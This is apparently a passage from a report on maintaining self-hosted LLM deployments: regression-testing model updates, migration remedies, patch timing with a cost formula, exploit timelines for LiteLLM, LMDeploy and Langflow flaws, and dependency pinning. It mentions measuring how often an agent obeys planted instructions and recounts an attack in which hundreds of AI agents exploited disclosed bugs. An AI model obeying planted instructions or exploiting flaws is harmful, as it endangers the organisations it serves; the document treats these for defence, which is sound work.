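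*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes running a fixed set of tests whenever the model, the prompts or the main documents change. The tests check for weakened refusals and leaks of sensitive data, but the paper doesn't measure how many problems they would catch. The engineer could add the tests for planted instructions and insecure code that she ran on the original model. She should report each result separately, because a combined score could improve with better coding even if security got worse.

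These tests need more cases than people tend to expect. Suppose the old model follows planted instructions in 2% of attempts and the new one in 5%. Fifty attempts with each model would produce about one hijack before the update and two or three after it, a difference that could easily be chance. It takes about 600 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual level of statistical significance. If each attempt takes five minutes and 20 run at once, all 1,200 take about five hours.

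### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is a fixed output schema, a precise description of the fields an answer must contain. Asking a model to follow the schema is less reliable than having the engine enforce it. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, a Llama model called the wrong tool in 22 of 100 cases, even with its official chat template. Strict enforcement reduced this to zero, but the model then completed only 61 of 100 tasks, compared with 80 when it wrote its actions as ordinary text. A request can also fit the schema and still name the wrong file.

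The program that reads the answers can instead tolerate small differences in format. When Xu and Wu moved from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points under strict marking, but by only 0.04 points under looser marking that ignored some surface differences in format. A small translation layer that removes an unwanted heading or code marker could therefore prevent most such failures. It should reject anything ambiguous, especially in a tool request, because a wrong guess there could run the wrong command.

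A gateway such as LiteLLM can act as a larger translation layer. Only about 3% of the changes in Kim's study were in code that already had such a layer. Those changes added a median of 20 lines, compared with 8 in code without a layer. The raw figures therefore don't show that a layer reduces the work, though the applications with one may have been more complex. Adding a layer during the switch took a median of 164 lines. A gateway also gives the company another program to patch, and LiteLLM has had serious flaws.

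Rewriting prompts for the new model helped Verint little. Casey and colleagues tried the provider's advice, an automatic tool from Amazon and an optimisation program. None of the resulting prompts was clearly better on both of their test sets, and Amazon's tool made answers on one set less accurate. A more modest approach is to keep the old prompts and fix only those that fail. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the company Tursio did this with a fixed set of test tasks, which reduced the time needed to switch models from a couple of months to a couple of weeks.

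Compatibility training is meant to prevent negative flips. Echterhoff and colleagues trained the new model's adapter further on the task's examples. Where the adapted model predicted the next token correctly, the training kept it close to the new model; elsewhere, it pulled it towards the old one. For the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, this reduced negative flips on HellaSwag from 10.3% to 6.1% of questions and raised accuracy from 72.9% to 79.5%. It helped little when the new model was already much better, and negative flips on the same test rose slightly in the update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2. The company would need training data for each task and have to repeat the training for every new base model. The method doesn't cover a change of tokenizer, and it could pass on the old model's flaws, including insecure behaviour.

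The company could also keep the old model running and send it the requests that the new one seems likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tried this with the 10% of requests that looked riskiest, based on signals such as the new model's confidence and how differently the two models rated the same answer. In the best of three examples, this repaired 29% of the negative flips on a set of Python problems and raised overall accuracy by 1.8 points. In another, it repaired 31% but left overall accuracy unchanged, because the old model got an equal number of other cases wrong. No signal worked best for every task and update, so the engineer would have to choose one using her own cases. She would also need room for both models on two servers, and would have to keep patching the software for each.

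## Deciding when to update and what to review again

The engineer has to plan engine updates in days and weight updates in months. Engine developers frequently publish security fixes, so an engine that nobody updates accumulates publicly known flaws. Developers of open-weight models rarely repair weights they have released. When Alibaba improves a Qwen model, it usually publishes a new one, which brings its own negative flips (inputs the old model handled correctly but the new one gets wrong).

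If researchers find a dangerous behavior in her current model, such as Qwen3.8's invention of web addresses, there will probably be no patch, and she will have to rely on the egress allowlist and filters until she has tested a replacement. She can't keep old weights forever, though, because a future engine release may drop support for their design, and she would then need an older engine with known flaws to run them.

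### What each kind of update invalidates

If the engineer records the files and versions she tested beside each audit result, she can see which results an update invalidates. An engine update doesn't affect a matching hash for the weights, but it may change how often the agent follows planted instructions, because that depends on the weights, the template, the adapter and how the engine handles tool calls.

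| Update | Audit findings it invalidates | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Engine security patch | Known flaws in the engine; whether loading a package runs code | Vulnerability lookup, isolation script, a few dozen questions with known answers, one small job per tool |
| Engine feature release | The same, plus default settings, open network addresses, tool-call recognition and answer quality | All of the above, a comparison of settings, and the full set of saved cases |
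| Template fix | The exact text the model receives; resistance to planted instructions | Line-by-line comparison, converted sample conversations, tool-call counts, planted instructions |
| New quantised copy | The file's identity; all results on behaviour | Hashes, weight comparison with the original, saved cases, planted instructions, insecure code |
| Retrained adapter | All results on behaviour with that adapter | Base model's hash, review of the training examples, saved cases, planted instructions, insecure code |
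| New model | Everything about the package and its behaviour; prompts and adapters made for the old model | The full audit, starting with provenance |

The first two rows can overlap. vLLM's developers dealt with one of the ShadowMQ flaws by making a new engine core the default, so users got the security fix and a major change together. The engineer should choose her tests based on what changed rather than the label in the release notes.

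A finding can also become outdated when the company has changed nothing. In April 2026, LiteLLM's developers disclosed CVE-2026-42271, which let anyone with a valid key run commands on the gateway. A company that gave keys only to trusted employees could reasonably have put off the patch. But Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) explains that researchers then found a way to exploit the flaw without a key, by using another flaw in Starlette, a web library that LiteLLM uses. By June, CISA had confirmed that attackers were exploiting the LiteLLM flaw. When the engineer postpones a patch, she should write down why, so that she can reconsider if the reason no longer holds.

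### A staged update

Suppose vLLM's developers publish a routine release. The engineer downloads it on the quarantine machine, pins the exact version by its hash and stores it on the mirror, marked as unapproved. Then she compares it with the old version. An engine release may contain hundreds of changes, too many for one person to review, so she concentrates on the release notes, default settings, dependencies and the code that reads files or network requests.

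Next she scans the files, looks up the new versions in a vulnerability database and runs the tests from the table in a sealed environment. Those tests use old cases, so she then uses shadow traffic. The gateway sends copies of real requests to the new version, but developers see only the old version's answers. The shadow agent runs in its own tool environment without passwords, so it can't change real systems. Shadow traffic can reveal crashes, slow answers and malformed tool requests under a realistic load. It takes computing power, so a company with two servers might copy only one request in ten.

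In a partial rollout, only some developers start using the new version. If each server can run the model alone, the engineer updates one and leaves the other unchanged. The gateway keeps each developer on one server, so no job changes version halfway through. If the update breaks one job in 50, about 150 jobs must run for a 95% chance of seeing the fault. She should decide beforehand what would make her stop, such as twice the usual number of rejected tool requests, because a bad result is easy to explain away afterwards.

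Stopping means rolling back to the previous version. She keeps the old engine, weights, template, adapter and settings as one set, since an old engine with a new template may be an untested combination. She should practise the rollback once before she needs it. Rolling back a security patch reopens the flaw, so she first has to block the vulnerable feature some other way.

### How quickly attackers use new flaws

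These stages take days, but attackers sometimes need only hours. On 21 April 2026, GitHub's main advisory page listed a flaw in LMDeploy, an engine for language and image models. In *CVE-2026-33626* (2026), the security company Sysdig reports that an attacker used the flaw against its decoy server 12 hours and 31 minutes later. Nobody had published a working exploit, but the advisory named the affected file and the missing check. The attacker made the server request internal addresses, beginning with the cloud metadata address. LMDeploy's developers had posted the advisory on their project page on 18 April, so anyone who followed that page had about three and a half days' notice before the attack.

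LMDeploy is much less popular than vLLM or Ollama, so running an obscure engine doesn't protect you. But the software company's engine, unlike a decoy, isn't open to the whole internet. Cases like this one also attract attention because they are fast.

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports data from VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks on known flaws. VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its list of exploited ones in the first half of 2026, 28 of them in AI products. For 23.4% of the 495, exploitation had begun by the day the CVE record appeared, compared with 28.9% in 2025. The median time from the CVE record to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. Most flaws never reach the list. New entries equalled only 1.4% of the number of new CVE records, though some of the newly recorded flaws may be added years later.

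The Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks the same interval, gives a far more alarming number. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* (2026), its average fell from nearly a year in 2021 to just over a day in 2026. Much of the difference from VulnCheck's figures probably comes from how the two sources group flaws. VulnCheck includes old flaws that attackers began exploiting only recently. The Clock seems to group flaws by year of disclosure. If so, its 2026 average can include only flaws that attackers exploited within months, and it will rise as slower cases are added. Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* (2026) also quotes the Clock, but refers readers to a critique of its data. VulnCheck and the Clock both leave out flaws with no known exploitation, so neither gives the chance that a particular flaw will lead to an attack.

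It is also unclear how much AI has changed the pace. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that the change is measurable. Garrity calls the impact "real but modest" and found that attackers had used only 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI. Individual cases show what is possible, however. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose agents started with a rough idea of the bug and found an exploit before the public patch. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes an August attack that exploited two bugs in a print-management program four days after they were disclosed. One person directed several hundred agents, which ran on a cheap open-weight model and broke into 395 organisations.

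Defenders are much slower. Organisations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit, according to a Moody's report covered in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026). Tenable (2026) reports a median of 43 days from Verizon's data, up from 32.

### Urgent patches

With so many new flaws and so few attacks, the engineer needs a way to decide which patches are urgent. In June, CISA (2026) directed American federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and defer the rest. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, lists the directive's four questions: whether the system is open to the public, whether attackers are known to exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and whether it gives them total control. If all four answers are yes, the agency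 has three days to fix the flaw and must check whether someone has already broken in. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt these deadlines.

Wiley Rein calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and worries that people will take them as a schedule for every organisation. For a company with one security engineer, the permission to defer updates is at least as useful as the deadlines. Her engine isn't open to the public, so few of its flaws would fall under the three-day rule. But an intruder already on the office network could still reach it, so she has a good reason not to wait three months.

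Her emergency route should begin with a stopgap, because a usable patch may not exist yet. Attackers began exploiting a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, less than 20 hours after its disclosure in March 2026, when only a development version contained the fix. Users couldn't require a login without disabling the feature for sharing public workflows, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw CVE-2026-33017 Triggers Attacks within 20 Hours of Disclosure* (2026). For the LMDeploy flaw, Sysdig suggests removing image links from requests or turning off image models until the operator can update. For LiteLLM's flaw, the stopgap was to block the two vulnerable addresses and replace the stored keys.

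Before installing the patch, the engineer saves the logs and a copy of the running container, because reinstalling can destroy evidence of a break-in. She then checks the new file's hash, runs the isolation script and the questions with known answers, and updates both servers the same day. She skips the shadow traffic and runs the longer tests after the update. At least one other employee should know how to do this in case she is away.

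### The cost of each day's delay

Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, treated the choice as a balance between two risks. If a company patches too early, a faulty patch may break its systems, and if it patches too late, an attacker may get in first. A simple version of this idea gives the expected cost of waiting *d* days as

*C*(*d*) = *hLd* + *bB* exp(−*d*/*t*).

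In the first term, *h* is the chance per day that an attacker gets in through the unpatched flaw, and *L* is the loss if that happens. In the second, *b* is the chance that the update contains a fault that would break something, and *B* is the loss if it does. Testing gradually uncovers such faults, and *t* is the number of days it takes to reduce the risk of one to about 37% of its original level. After 2*t* days, about 14% remains.

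To find the cheapest delay, the engineer differentiates the cost and sets the result to zero:

*hL* − (*bB*/*t*) exp(−*d*/*t*) = 0.

Rearranging gives exp(−*d*/*t*) = *thL*/(*bB*), and taking logarithms gives

*d*∗ = *t* ln(*bB*/(*thL*)).

At a delay of *d*∗, waiting another day adds as much risk of a break-in as it removes in risk of a fault. If *d*∗ is negative, any delay increases the total risk, so the best delay is zero.

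These figures for the software company are illustrative. Suppose a break-in would cost $2 million (*L*), an update has a 20% chance (*b*) of containing a breaking fault that would cost $100,000 (*B*), and testing has a time scale of three days (*t*). If the engine is open to the internet and *h* is 0.005, each day of delay costs $10,000 in expected losses. Then *bB* is $20,000 and *thL* is $30,000, so the logarithm is negative and the company should patch at once. If isolation cuts *h* to 0.0002, each day of delay costs $400, and the best delay becomes 3 × ln(20,000/1,200), or about 8.4 days.

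| Delay | Expected cost, exposed engine | Expected cost, isolated engine |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 1 day | $24,300 | $14,700 |
| 3 days | $37,400 | $8,600 |
| 8 days | $81,400 | $4,600 |
| 30 days | $300,000 | $12,000 |

Isolation saves the company about $15,000 on this one update by giving the engineer time to test it. Only the product *hL* matters, so she would gain the same time by keeping *h* at 0.005 and reducing the possible loss to $80,000, for instance by removing passwords and source code from the server. If testing were faster, with a time scale of one day instead of three, a delay of about 17 hours would be justified even for the exposed engine.

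Nobody knows *h* precisely, but the best delay depends on its logarithm, so errors in the estimate have a fairly small effect. If *h* is really twice the engineer's estimate, the best delay is only about two days shorter.

Beattie and colleagues use a slightly different rule, which is to patch once the expected cost of not patching reaches the cost of patching. With the exposed engine's figures, and ignoring installation labour, that would happen after about 1.3 days. But the total cost rises from the start, so the crossing point isn't generally the cheapest time to patch.

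### Weaknesses of the formula

The first term grows linearly, so the exposed engine's chance of a break-in would reach 100% after 200 days and then exceed it. *Security Implications of User Non-compliance Behavior to Software Updates* (2024) uses the curve 1 − exp(−*λt*), which never exceeds 1. At Moody's median of 87 days, the linear term gives 43.5% and the curve gives 35%. For delays of a week or two, the results are nearly the same.

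A constant *h* is a more serious simplification. The danger may be close to zero until someone works out an exploit, then jump within hours. It can also change with news about a different flaw, as happened with LiteLLM. The engineer should recalculate whenever an exploit appears or she installs a stopgap. If attacks began before the disclosure, she also has to look for signs of a break-in, because a quick patch won't undo the damage.

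The second term assumes that somebody is testing the update. If the engineer only waits for other users to complain, the risk of a fault falls much more slowly. Beattie and colleagues examined 112 patches from 1999 to 2001 and found that vendors had revised or withdrawn 20 of them (18%), close to the illustrative 20%. For half of the 20, the problem became known within 17.5 days, which corresponds to a *t* of about 25 days on the formula's curve. The best delay for the isolated engine would then be 17 days, at an expected cost of about $17,000, compared with $4,600 if she runs her own tests. These patches are old, and engines may have a different fault rate. Beattie and colleagues joke that waiting would work much less well if everyone did it.

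The formula treats each update separately, but postponed updates pile up, and skipping ahead ten releases is more likely to break something than moving up one. The engineer's time is also limited. *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (2022), a study of healthcare organisations, lists lack of staff among the known causes of delay. Adding everything up in dollars also hides the difference between leaking a customer's code and losing an afternoon's work. Ioannidis, Pym and Williams instead model patching as a trade-off between confidentiality and availability, so an organisation can weight the two differently.

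Finally, the formula leaves out the chance that the update itself is malicious. This risk is highest just after a release and falls as people inspect the update, which is a reason to wait briefly even when testing is quick.

### Automatic updating and long-term pinning

Automatic updating looks most useful when attackers move quickly and there are few staff to install updates. A server that installs fixes overnight is exposed for far less time than one that takes 87 days. Automatic updating also works when the owner doesn't know that a release contains a security fix, so Ollama's unlabelled patch for the memory leak would have protected anyone who used it. Phil Venables, a former security chief at Google Cloud quoted by Help Net Security, argues that faster attacks reinforce the need to keep systems continuously up to date.

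The malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026 are the best argument for pinning. They were available for only about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. FutureSearch's *Have you been pwned?* examined the 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM and found that only 283 had version rules that kept the malicious releases out. The other 88% allowed a malicious release, including 1,671 packages that didn't restrict the version at all.

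*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) reports that LiteLLM's build system used an unpinned copy of Trivy, a security scanner. Dholakia and Jaff believe a compromised version of Trivy ran there and gave the attackers the publishing passwords. LiteLLM's developers have since begun pinning their build tools and plan to wait before adopting new versions.

However, pinning has to cover every package, including those that other packages bring in. In *Pinning Is Futile*, He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025) simulated a year of updates for 20,000 projects that use npm, the main package system for JavaScript, with and without pinning the packages that developers had chosen directly. The packages these brought in still updated automatically. On average, pinning reduced the number of entry points for automatic malicious updates only from 432 to 428, while the number of packages with known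 vulnerabilities rose from 2.13 to 2.70. In projects with 498 or more packages, pinning increased the number of entry points because of the way npm resolves conflicts between versions.

In the simulation, nobody ever updated the pinned packages, so its results reflect the harm from neglect as much as from pinning. The effect in large projects is also specific to npm. But Python packages bring in other packages too, so the software company should pin the complete list of packages. It can do this with a lock file, which records the exact version of every package, or by pinning the whole container image by its hash.

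A cooldown is a compromise between the two policies. The update program ignores each new version until it has been public for a set number of days, which gives other people time to spot a malicious one. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined this setting in Dependabot, GitHub's update program. Only 135 of 1,462 popular projects had adopted it within ten months. Among the configurations with a general delay, 64.3% used seven days. A cooldown of that length would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM releases. In 2024, after a long campaign to win the maintainer's trust, an attacker planted a backdoor in the compression tool XZ Utils. A seven-day cooldown would not have stopped it, because it went unnoticed for about a month.

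A cooldown needs an exception for urgent fixes, but the exception works only if someone has labelled the fix as urgent. Even so, a seven-day cooldown would have delayed an unlabelled fix such as Ollama's by only a week, whereas its CVE record took 69 days to appear.

The software company should pin every version of its engine and gateway and let a program propose updates after a week. The engineer then tests and approves them, and uses the emergency route for any flaw attackers can already exploit. A developer's laptop that runs Ollama on its own and holds no valuable passwords is better suited to automatic updates, if the updater checks signatures properly. The weights should stay pinned everywhere until the engineer has audited a replacement.
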